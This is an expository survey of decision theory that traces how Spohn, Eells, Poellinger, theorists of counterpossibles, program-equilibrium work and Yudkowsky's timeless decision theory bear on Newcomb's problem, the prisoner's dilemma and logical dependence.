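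Ordinary causal models contain no decision nodes, and no arrows lead into their action nodes, so anything an act does not influence is probabilistically independent of it. Spohn's reflexive model adds the decision nodes, which lets the agent also consider the effects of being in a certain state of mind.

The toxin puzzle shows why this matters. In Spohn's version, the reward is $10,000. If you wait to decide until you are standing in front of the glass, your decision affects only whether you drink and become ill, because the scan is already over. But the reward is for deciding before midnight, and that decision affects both tonight's scan and whether you drink tomorrow. You should therefore decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, and tomorrow you should carry out the decision without reconsidering it.

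Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If your decision precedes the forecast, it can influence both the forecast and your later act. The table shows each problem's graph, first with the decision node and then without it.

| Problem and timing | With the decision node | Without the decision node | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, late decision | decision → drinking → illness; scan → reward | drinking → illness; scan → reward | Don't drink |
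| Toxin, early decision | decision → drinking → illness; decision → scan → reward | drinking → illness; drinking → scan → reward | Drink |
| Newcomb, late decision | hidden factor → decision → act → money; hidden factor → forecast → money | act → money; forecast → money | Take both boxes |
| Newcomb, early decision | decision → act → money; decision → forecast → money | act → money; act → forecast → money | Take one box |

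Spohn's arrow from the act to the earlier forecast records a correlation, not backward causation. When he removes a common cause from a graph, its effects are still correlated, so he must draw an arrow between them. He always draws it away from the act, because the next step deletes every arrow that leads into an action node. He argues that whether the other effect comes before or after the act makes no difference to the causal structure.

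Applying the usual causal formula to the reduced graph gives one-boxing and two-boxing the same values as EDT does. But Spohn does not rely on evidence in general, and in the smoking lesion problem he advises people who want to smoke to do so. He advises against smoking only in a variant where the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some separate route. A rational person who knew this would not form the desire.

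One objection is that you could decide on one box, wait for the predictor to fill it, and then take both. Spohn answers that this would not be a decision to take one box. Being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and if you expect to decide again later, you have not yet decided. Someone can, however, honestly promise to marry and then change their mind two weeks later. But the graph shows the problem from the point of view of an agent who is deciding, for whom each act results from only one decision. Spohn thus relies on something like McClennen's resolute choice. Critics of McClennen can still ask why an agent who can reconsider should not do so.

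### Being committed all along

In the toxin puzzle, you hear the offer before the scan, so you can decide before it, but in Newcomb's problem you may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that "you were committed to one-box all along", and that deliberating merely reveals this to you. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held long before anyone asked. The predictor could have detected your commitment by observing how consistently rational you were. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his treatment of Newcomb's problem, but he insists it is the only weak part.

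The difficulty comes from treating the decision as a mental state that occurs at a particular time, since such a state must precede the forecast to cause it. Dai's theory has no such requirement, because the output of an algorithm has no date. A predictor can compute it on Monday and the agent on Friday, and both results depend on what the algorithm returns. The agent therefore doesn't need to commit early, but applying the theory requires supposing that a computation returned something it could not return.

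Spohn also comes close to updatelessness by placing the decision early. A reflexive model uses the agent's beliefs at the first decision node. Spohn does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but if that node came before the coin toss, heads and tails would have equal weight, the decision would influence Omega's forecast, and paying would be worth $4,950 more than refusing. An agent who first heard of the game after tails would have to discover that they had been committed to paying all along. This gives Dai's verdict and part of his rule, but it relies on a shared physical cause instead of logical dependence.

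### Eells's hidden cause

Ellery Eells had included the agent's decision in his causal model in 1982 and concluded that one should take both boxes. As Spohn explains, Eells began from the correlation between act and forecast. Since neither causes the other, they must have a common cause, according to a principle of Hans Reichenbach's. Eells took this cause to be some unknown factor, causally prior to the decision, that influences both the predictor and the agent's beliefs and desires, which in turn determine what the agent does.

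Eells holds that you know your own beliefs and desires when you choose, so the act gives you no further evidence about the hidden factor. Suppose that 30% of people in exactly your state of mind find the million, whichever act they perform. One-boxing then has an expected value of $300,000 and two-boxing $301,000. This calculation uses credences conditional on the act, so on his view even an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes.

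Eells and Spohn disagree about whether the forecast depends on the decision or on something that came before it. The usual story of the predictor doesn't settle this. In the dependency equilibria paper, Spohn claims only that an agent may adopt his picture, because it is unclear how the predictor works. His picture does not easily fit a predictor who runs a copy of the agent's code. The forecast would then depend on the copy's decision, which the agent's own decision does not cause. Both decisions come from the same code, as in Eells's graph.

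### Dependency equilibria

The same paper extends the argument to the prisoner's dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would do better by changing their act while the other player's behaviour stayed the same. In what Spohn calls a dependency equilibrium, the players' acts may be correlated, and each player evaluates each of their own acts using the probabilities of the other player's acts given that act. Any act a player might perform must have an expected utility at least as high as that of any alternative.

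Take the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let x be the probability that each player cooperates. In one family of these equilibria, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if you cooperate, and x/2 if you defect. The two acts are then worth

cooperate: 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x

defect: 3 × x/2 + 1 × (1 − x/2) = 1 + x

For example, if x = 0.5, the other player cooperates with probability 0.75 if you do and 0.25 if you don't, and both acts have an expected payoff of 1.5. The equilibria range from mutual defection at x = 0, where each player gets 1, to mutual cooperation at x = 1, where each gets 2. Spohn holds that rational players will choose the equilibrium that is best for both.

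Mathematically, cooperation is stable if the acts are correlated in the right way, but this result leaves the source of the correlation unexplained. Spohn attributes it to the players' decision situations, which he thinks influence each other over time. He argues that players should see their decisions as entangled in this way even if they cannot communicate. This is the weakest part of the theory, since prisoners in separate cells appear to have no such influence on each other. Spohn grants that both should defect if they have none, and he says he remains uncertain about extending his argument to games.

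### Poellinger's epistemic contours

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, responds to Spohn by adding non-causal links to causal graphs. These links, which Poellinger calls "epistemic contours", connect variables that an agent knows to be bound by logic, mathematics or meaning. For example, a temperature in Celsius determines the same temperature in Fahrenheit, but neither causes the other.

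In an ordinary causal graph, setting a variable from outside removes the arrows that lead into it, so its former causes no longer affect it. An epistemic contour survives this operation, so if you set one of two variables it links, the other takes the corresponding value. All arrows into either variable disappear. To prevent causal loops, Poellinger also merges the linked variables into one and checks that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

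If a contour connects the act with the forecast, choosing one box also fixes a forecast of one-boxing. The causal theorist's usual method then favours one box, without the agent having to decide in advance. But a contour is an exact one-to-one relation, so it suits a perfect predictor better than one who is right 95% of the time. The graph also doesn't show why the act and the forecast are linked. The modeller has to supply the reason, which could be a shared computation or a matter of definition. Poellinger's paper appeared four years after Dai's post, so it is a parallel development rather than an anticipation.

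### Copies with no common history

Lewis and Eells reject one-boxing, while the other accounts can all support cooperation or one-boxing in some case. To see how the accounts differ, suppose two deterministic agents come into existence in regions of the universe that have never influenced each other. By chance, they are exact copies. They face a prisoner's dilemma in identical surroundings, and both know all this.

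| Author | What connects the choices | Verdict for the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rapoport | The symmetry of the game | Cooperate |
| Hofstadter | Shared reasoning | Cooperate, if both are superrational |
| Lewis | Evidence only | Defect |
| Horgan | A backtracking conditional | Depends on what the conditional preserves |
| Leslie | Similar natures | Cooperate |
| Eells | A shared cause behind the decision | Defect |
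| Spohn | A shared cause, or mutual influence between decisions | Defect |
| Poellinger | Known non-causal links | Cooperate, if a contour connects the acts |

These verdicts come from applying each author's stated reasons to the case. The result is clearest for Spohn, who holds that every correlation needs a causal explanation. Neither agent's decision affects the other's, so removing the decision nodes leaves no arrow between the acts.

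Horgan's conditional is harder to apply to exact copies than to a predictor. If you trace a different choice back to a difference in your own past, the other agent's past doesn't have to change, because the two pasts are unconnected. You could instead hold fixed that the agents are exact copies, and then the other agent would have chosen differently too. But that no longer relies on the earlier causes that made the conditional plausible in the predictor's case.

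An ordinary evidential decision theorist would also cooperate here, so the example does not show whether the reason to cooperate is evidence, similarity or shared computation. The smoking lesion separates evidence from the other two, and Leslie's remarks about the twins imply the same answer as FDT in that case. To separate similarity from computation, we need a predictor that does not resemble the agent, such as one that reads the agent's source code and proves a theorem about its output without running it. Leslie explains prediction through replicas, but this case has no replica whose choice the agent could quasi-cause. Dai's rule still applies, because what the predictor can prove depends on what the algorithm returns.

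## Reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different

A predictor who proves a theorem about an agent's source code only has to reason correctly about a function, but the agent has a harder task. Suppose its decision function returns "two boxes" for Newcomb's problem. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent must ask what would follow if the function returned "one box" instead. Since a function's value for a given input is a mathematical fact, the agent is supposing a mathematical falsehood, much like asking what two calculators would show if 6288 + 1048 were 7337.

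A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They want an operator that revises the agent's beliefs to fit a scenario in which any given logical sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on the function's output. Nobody knows how to construct such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai's "mathematical intuition" also leaves this problem unsolved.

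### Why every counterpossible comes out true

On the standard account of conditionals, which Stalnaker (1968) and Lewis (1973) developed, "If A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. Both also helped to develop CDT. Here is how Lewis's version treats "If the function returned 'one box', the opaque box would be full":

1. Look for possible worlds in which the function returns "one box".
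2. Mathematical facts are the same in every possible world, so there are none.
3. The conditional is false only if there are such worlds and the box is empty in one of the closest.
4. The conditional is therefore true.

The same steps show that "If the function returned 'one box', the opaque box would be empty" is also true. Stalnaker reaches this result by assigning impossible suppositions to an absurd world where every sentence is true.

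This ruins any calculation of expected utility. In one version of CDT, the weight of an outcome is the agent's credence that the act would lead to it. Suppose we replace the act with the function's output, and the agent knows that the output is "two boxes". The agent then has a credence of 1 in every conditional that starts "if the output were 'one box'". The payoffs of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 each get a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 4 and one-boxing appears to be worth $2,002,000. Outcomes that aren't part of the problem, such as winning a billion dollars, would also get a weight of 1.

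Some philosophers still think the standard account is correct. Timothy Williamson, who defends it, discusses two claims in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. One is that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and the other is that if whales were fish they would behave just as they do. The standard account makes both true, though they seem to conflict, because whales are mammals by nature.

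Opponents point out that mathematicians and computer scientists seem to distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones. Matthias Jenny (2018) gives examples from the theory of computation. It seems true that if an algorithm could decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, an algorithm could also decide which programs halt, but false that an algorithm could then decide every question of arithmetic. Both conditionals are counterpossibles because no algorithm can decide validity. *The counterpossibles of science* replies to arguments of this kind that scientific practice has authority only if scientists themselves reason this way, not if philosophers merely attribute the reasoning to them.

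Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a similar example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve (P = NP), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

### Impossible worlds

Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) keeps the closest-world rule but adds worlds where impossible things happen, some of them closer to ours than others. In one of Nolan's examples, quoted in Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), a world where every proposition is true is very unlike ours, much more so than a world where Hobbes squared the circle but kept it secret. So it can be false that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, everyone would have heard about it.

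Nolan's paper was about conditionals and possibility, not choice. It appeared twelve years before Dai's post and would have let Dai state his theory without making every counterpossible true. But the paper does not specify which impossible worlds are closest. For example, the agent's function might return "one box" in two different impossible worlds. In the first, it returns this wherever anyone computes it, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing and the box is full. In the second, only the agent's own computation comes out differently, so the forecast is unchanged and the box is empty. Dai's theory requires the first to be closer, although the second differs from the actual world in fewer places.

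Williamson and Sandgren (a different Timothy Williamson) did apply impossible worlds to choice, to solve a problem for CDT that Arif Ahmed had raised. A scientist with a credence of 0.99 in a deterministic system of laws, L, must either endorse or deny L in a paper, and cares only about being right. Suppose L is true and determines that the scientist will endorse it. On Lewis's account, the closest possible world where the scientist denies L contains a small violation of L, so L is false there and the denial is correct. A similar argument covers a scientist who will deny L. Denying L therefore never looks worse than endorsing it, and CDT permits the scientist to deny a theory they are almost sure of.

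Williamson and Sandgren let the closest world be an impossible one, where L is still true but the scientist does what L rules out. Endorsing L is then worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. To get this result, they rank worlds first by how well they match the actual laws and past, and then by how few impossible facts they contain. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is part of the past, so this ranking holds the contents of the box fixed and supports two-boxing. They used Nolan's impossible worlds to repair CDT, but their ranking rules out the dependence that Dai needed.

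Game theorists also took up impossible worlds after 2009. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) uses structures of this kind to model a limited set of hypothetical situations. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) is closer to the problem of an agent who reasons about its own function. A player who is good enough at logic may conclude that departing from their strategy is logically impossible, so the closest world in which they do is an impossible one. But the model includes a function that specifies the closest world, so it assumes the ranking that UDT lacks.

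### Mathematical explanations and grounding

Some species of cicada emerge only every 13 or 17 years. A common explanation is that these numbers are prime, so the cicadas rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. In 2017, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley analysed explanations like this by asking what would have happened if 13 had not been prime. They imagined that 13 had extra factors, kept as much of the rest of arithmetic as they could without contradiction, and worked out the effect on the cicadas. Their model treats the mathematical fact as a variable that influences physical variables.

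This is very similar to the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in the same year, where a change in a function's output changes every physical system that depends on it. But Baron and his co-authors were studying explanation, and nobody chooses whether 13 is prime. Their method also requires the modeller to already know how the cicadas depend on arithmetic.

An agent may not know which parts of the world depend on its own function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise its algorithm in another program written in an unfamiliar language or deliberately obscured. They also consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a source of randomness and an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act. Finding all such partial copies is harder than finding exact ones, and it is even less clear how to treat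 a program that correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

Metaphysicians study a more general relation called grounding, which supports non-causal explanations. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, but Socrates does not cause the set to exist. Jonathan Schaffer (2016) represents grounding with the same kind of equations that others use for causation, and Alastair Wilson argues that grounding is a type of causation. Wilson also argued in 2018 that grounding requires some counterpossibles to be non-trivial. His *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics* (2021) explores other uses for counterpossibles, such as describing what the world would be like if a false physical theory were true.

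If grounding is a kind of causation, CDT might seem to include logical dependence already. The fact that a function returns a certain output could ground, or at least explain, both the agent's act and a simulator's forecast:

output → act

output → forecast

But a causal decision theorist considers changes to the act, and no arrow leads from the act to the forecast. To get Dai's verdict, the agent must consider changes to the output, just as Spohn's agent considers changes to an earlier decision. Grounding might therefore supply the arrows, but not the reason to consider changes to the output. Whether the mathematical fact explains what a computer does is also debatable, because the computer's circuits already cause every step. Schaffer and Wilson proposed these ideas to account for explanation and did not apply them to this question about choice.

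### Uncertainty about logic

An agent doesn't know what its function will return until it finishes deliberating, so it could treat each output as uncertain instead of supposing something it knows to be impossible. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Savage noticed that, under this rule, someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

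Ian Hacking (1967) responded with a weaker standard, under which a proposition remains possible for a person until they work out that it is false. Daniel Garber (1983) wanted to explain how scientists learn from logical discoveries, such as Einstein's finding that general relativity implied a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already observed. Garber treated "this theory implies that observation" as a claim that could have a credence between 0 and 1.

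In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked gave an algorithm for assigning such credences. It treats credences as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If a distant digit of π can't be predicted efficiently, the algorithm's credence that the digit is 7 settles near 10%.

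Hacking was working on a problem about betting and Garber on one about science, and neither used logical uncertainty to work out what depends on one's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with counterpossibles. Such a theory would help while the agent is still undecided. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.3 that its function returns "one box", and believes the forecast is 99% accurate either way. Then its credence that the box is full, given that the function returns "one box", is 0.99. The agent can compare the outputs this way without supposing anything it knows to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the resulting theory as an evidential version of FDT.

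But once the agent learns that the function returns "two boxes", its credence in the other output is 0 and the conditional credence is undefined. Even before that, conditional credences may be a poor guide to what would follow from a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that you would take the $1, you might infer that you had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. This inference doesn't show that taking the $1 would make you richer. An unexpected output from your decision function could be misleading evidence in the same way.

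### Schwarz's three objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT's use of impossible suppositions on three grounds. The first is that anything follows from a contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction, and then rejects the supposition. If FDT used suppositions in the same way, a false claim about its output would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars, and that it held a round square.

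Soares and Fallenstein had already found a program that goes wrong for this reason. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each action looks for a proof that the action leads to that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it finds no proof that either action gives 3. It then proves that cooperating gives 2, and cooperates. But suppose it advises another agent, which always chooses Low in a problem where High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The program can prove in arithmetic that this agent doesn't choose Medium, so it can also prove "if the agent chooses Medium, the outcome is 3", because the "if" part is false. If it considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

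The program does not make this mistake about its own choice. Suppose arithmetic proved that the program would not take a certain action. The program could then prove that this action led to the best outcome, and would take it or another action with an equally good proof. Taking the first action would contradict the original proof, so if there is such a proof, the program takes another action that really does lead to the best outcome. This answers Schwarz's first objection, but only for agents that reason by proof about a deterministic world. It also requires the program to detect when no proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do.

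Schwarz's second objection is that the agent's revised credences would no longer be probabilities. An agent who supposes that its function returns "one box" should presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise it might doubt that 0 and 1 are different. But basic arithmetic implies that the function returns "two boxes". The agent would then be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something it rules out, which the laws of probability forbid.

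Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that this confuses the agent's language with the theorist's. Suppose the agent imagines scenarios in which it would call "P and not P" true. The theorist can still divide the scenarios into those where the agent would accept this sentence and those where it would not. The probabilities of the two groups add up to 1, even though the agent's description of a scenario is contradictory. This reply shows that the revised credences can be probabilities, but it doesn't show which credences the agent should have.

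The third objection is that we have no good account of how to suppose a general proposition, even a possible one. If we suppose that someone struck a match at noon, we can keep the earlier history fixed and follow the effects, but a function's output for a given input has no time or place. Schwarz considers a function that in fact returns B in this problem and B′ in another, and asks whether it would still return B′ there if it returned A here. If not, the agent might choose A because of the benefits of a different act in the other problem.

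Dai's 2010 rule avoids part of this difficulty because each supposition specifies a whole input-output map and so covers both problems. But the supposition does not determine what other people's programs would do if this map were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may be contradictory, and that FDT needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about other people's predictions. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who is unsure of a conjecture is not supposing something they know to be false.

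### Being the kind of agent who chooses A

Schwarz also suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is possible because some possible agents would choose A.

Kocurek develops the idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function". The phrase can refer to one particular function, whose outputs are fixed, or to whichever function describes how you decide. Similarly, "the number of planets" can refer to the number eight, which could not have been seven, or to however many planets there are, which could have been seven. A different function could have described how you decide, so on the second reading your decision function could have had a different output.

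Kocurek thinks the second reading gives FDT's usual verdicts, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it has and would stay certain while supposing that this function returned something else. People rarely know themselves that well, but Kocurek notes that an artificial agent with access to its source code might. The LessWrong post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* treats decision theory as being about what source code you should be running, a view close to Schwarz's substitute.

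Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar proposal, in which an agent with function d asks what would happen if it used another function, f. The predictor forecasts the output of d, so to make the forecast match the act, the agent has to make another impossible supposition, that everyone predicting d would predict as if d behaved like f.

Their argument applies unless the match comes from the predictor studying the agent, because in that case, if the agent had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied that person. The table compares the two suppositions, assuming that the agent holds unrelated parts of the world fixed.

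| Case | "My function returns A" | "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who studied the agent | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a copy made from the agent | Cooperate | Cooperate, if the agent was already of that kind before the copying |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with an exact copy that has no common history | Cooperate | Defect |
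| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who analysed code that matches the agent's only by chance | One box | Two boxes |

In the last two cases, supposing that you were a different kind of agent does not change the other program, so the two no longer match. You could insist that they still match because they compute the same function, but that would rely on logical dependence again. Schwarz's substitute can therefore replace logical dependence whenever the other party's behaviour comes from information about the agent, as it does in most realistic cases, but not in general.

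### Kment and Gallow

Boris Kment and Dmitri Gallow both write about conditionals as well as choice, so they were well placed to connect counterpossibles with decision theory. Kment's 2014 book *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* includes impossible worlds in its account of conditionals. But he takes a different approach to choice in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. There he uses another of Ahmed's examples, in which you are certain that determinism is true and must choose whether to raise your arm. Each option is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature rule out your raising it.

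| | Past and laws rule out raising | Past and laws do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | +$1 | −$10 |

Let p be your credence that the past and the laws rule out raising your arm. A causal decision theorist keeps p fixed, so raising your arm is worth $(11p − 1) and leaving it down is worth $(11p − 10). Raising it therefore seems $9 better. But if you raise your arm, the past and the laws did not rule it out, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to gain $1 if you leave it down.

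Kment's solution is to evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision does not affect. If you think those facts determine your choice, you then follow EDT. If you think they don't, you follow CDT, and if you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the forecast is 99% reliable and there is an even chance that the million is there. If you are certain that your choice is undetermined, two-boxing is better by $1,000. If you are certain that it is determined, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

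Kment counts grounding as a form of causation, but the theory does not include logical dependence. Under the theory, your decision affects only facts downstream of it, and the output of a mathematical function is not downstream. Two exact copies who were certain of determinism would cooperate under Kment's theory, as under FDT, but for a different reason. An agent with that certainty would also follow EDT in the smoking lesion problem and, on the standard reading, would not smoke, whereas FDT recommends smoking.

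Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, states CDT in a form that has an obvious place for a theory of counterpossibles. The value of an act A is

V(A) = C · would_A · D

where C lists your credences in the possible worlds, D lists how desirable they are, and would_A specifies what would happen in each world if you did A. In one of Gallow's examples, two boxes have the same contents. Each holds $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that you would take the left one, and $10 if the forecast was that you would take the right one. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 for the left box. Gallow holds that your choice doesn't change the contents, so the boxes are equally good. If would_A followed logical dependence, taking the left box would lead to $100 and taking the right would lead to $10, with no change to the formula. The formula therefore does not exclude Dai's idea. What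 excludes it is Gallow's view that only causal influence belongs in would_A.

Gallow argues that some apparent counterexamples to CDT are really problems for our theories of supposition. A separate paper, *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022), develops an account on which neither the laws nor the early history of the universe would have been different if you had chosen differently. Gallow and Kment face a problem of the same form as Dai's. They ask how to suppose a different act when the past and the laws determine what you do, while Dai needs to suppose a different output when mathematics determines what the function returns. Gallow and Kment both started from physical determinism, and neither extended the treatment to mathematical facts.

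Kocurek's 2024 paper joins the two subjects, following an earlier survey of accounts of counterpossibles, *Counterpossibles*. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but argues that FDT's problem with counterpossibles can be solved. Kocurek proposes reinterpreting a counterpossible's terms so that the "if" part becomes true, then checking whether the rest is true. Many reinterpretations are possible, and which are reasonable depends on the context. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which dependencies are useful to assume. Work from 2025 and 2026 that takes this further is hard to find. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco 2025) examines how credences in conditionals about one's own acts can turn into evidential ones, but this is a problem about possible acts. Logicians continue to study counterpossibles separately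 from decision theory, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

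## Programs as players, and the joining of the two ideas in 2009

Two computer programs can be identical, and one can read the other's source code, whereas people have at best rough replicas. Game theorists and philosophers were studying programs as players by the 1980s. In 2009 Dai described the agent, its copies and its predictors all as programs, which made it possible to state updatelessness and logical dependence in one rule.

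### Programs that read each other

The economist Preston McAfee, in a 1984 working paper, and J. V. Howard, in a 1988 article on the prisoner's dilemma, each described a program that cooperates when it meets itself. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Two people each submit a program. A computer gives both programs both texts, runs them, and pays the two people according to the programs' moves. One program they might submit works as follows:

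1. Compare the two texts.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. If they differ in any way, defect.

Suppose the other person has submitted this program, and the payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| You submit | The other program's move | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | Cooperate | 2 |
| "Always defect" | Defect | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | Defect | 0 |

If you change your program's text at all, the other program defects, and you can get at most 1. Neither person can gain by submitting a different program, so the matching pair is an equilibrium in which both programs cooperate in a game played only once.

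The arrangement is brittle because the test compares the programs' text rather than their behavior. If two programmers use different variable names, or one adds a blank line, their programs will defect against each other. If ten ways of writing the program are equally common, the chance of a match is 0.1 and the expected payoff is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, hardly better than mutual defection. "Always defect" against "always defect" is also an equilibrium.

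Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose your program always cooperates with its intended partner, which cooperates in return with probability 0.6. You get 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the other person gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If each program defects whenever the other program's text is not the one it expects, neither person gains by changing their own program. The theory therefore allows very lopsided bargains and does not determine which one rational players should choose.

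A less strict program might run the other one and base its move on the result. But if both do this, neither ever finishes, because each needs the other's result first. In 2014 a group including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein avoided this loop with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Let C be the claim that both cooperate. If there were a proof of C, both programs would find it and cooperate, so C would be true. Martin Löb proved that a system able to prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if their texts differ.

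Players in Tennenholtz's game choose whole policies, since each submits a program that assigns a move to every opposing program's text it might be given. But they don't need updateless reasoning, because they choose before anything has happened. They don't need logical dependence either, because the text one player submits causes the other program's move when the computer reads it. Dai's case for cooperation, by contrast, covers copies that never receive any information about each other.

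### Binmore and Danielson

The game theorist Ken Binmore drew a more negative conclusion in *Modeling Rational Players*, the first part of which appeared in 1987. Suppose a machine could predict any opponent. An opponent could run the same machine and do the opposite of what it predicts. Binmore used this kind of argument to show that perfect rationality, understood as a machine that always gets the right answer, is impossible. His players computed and predicted one another more than twenty years before Dai's post, but he did not conclude that they should treat their choices as linked. In a 1994 book he called the argument for cooperating with a twin a fallacy.

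The philosopher Peter Danielson was more sympathetic. *Artificial Morality* (1992) turns Gauthier's theory into computer programs and plays them against each other. Gauthier's people were only translucent, but Danielson's players can examine each other's programs, so he had to spell out what a cooperative disposition does.

A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate, including a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 against that program. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only if the other program's cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets 3. This result counts against Gauthier's version. A follower of Dai's theory would also defect, since an unconditional cooperator's move doesn't depend on the follower's output. Danielson's agents thus responded to what others' behaviour depends on, but the dependence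 again came from one program inspecting another.

### Drescher and von Korff

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006) goes further. Drescher, a computer scientist, treats people as machines whose choices the laws of physics determine. He argues that such a machine can reasonably act for the sake of something it does not cause, as long as that thing would be true if the machine acted. He recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, and he uses the argument to support cooperation and a version of the golden rule. Drescher took Newcomb's problem from the philosophical literature. His account defends choices in particular cases and does not give a formula for ranking policies by the prior.

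The *Timeline of decision theory* starts its account of progress with Drescher's book and labels everything up to 2006 "the bad old days". It also records a less well-known predecessor by Joshua von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley, whose conversations with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran were the subject of a blog post by Easwaran on 30 May 2007. Von Korff proposed planning all your future decisions to maximise your expected utility as you see it now, and then sticking to the plan. Someone who follows this plan takes one box in Newcomb's problem but may smoke in the lesion case.

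Von Korff also had a version of counterfactual mugging, two years before Nesov. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin, but only if the traveller would have given a beggar the penny. If a gold coin is worth 100 pennies, giving the penny is the better plan whenever the chance of meeting a god is above 1 in 101. Under this plan, the traveller gives the penny even after seeing that today's stranger is a beggar.

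Easwaran then considered a prisoner's dilemma between two people who both follow this procedure and each know that the other does. He suggested that they should cooperate, as long as each assumes that anyone following the procedure will make the same choice. A philosopher's blog post therefore contained forms of both updatelessness and logical dependence two years before Dai, though only as a sketch. The plan starts from "right now", so, like Savage's lifetime policy, it doesn't cover someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The assumption about other followers is closer to Hofstadter's superrationality than to a theory of computations. The post seems to have had little influence on the forum, where a reader pointed it out in 2013 under Nesov's post.

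### Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

When Dai posted his theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky had been referring to an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT) for some time. Dai opened *Towards a New Decision Theory* by saying there was little hope that TDT would be published soon, so he would combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. A reader complained in the comments that people kept invoking TDT although nobody could read it. Six days later, after Dai asked him a question, Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

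The summary argues that standard causal graphs leave out uncertainty about the results of calculations. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to compute 123 × 456, and you know the exact initial state of each. In a standard graph, once you know everything that influences two variables, and nothing about their joint effects, learning one should not change what you expect of the other. Yet if you learn that the Martian calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus. You already knew the physical facts, so your remaining uncertainty was about the product.

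Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the result of the abstract computation, with arrows to both displays. The node behaves much like an ordinary cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you would infer that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator is wrong.

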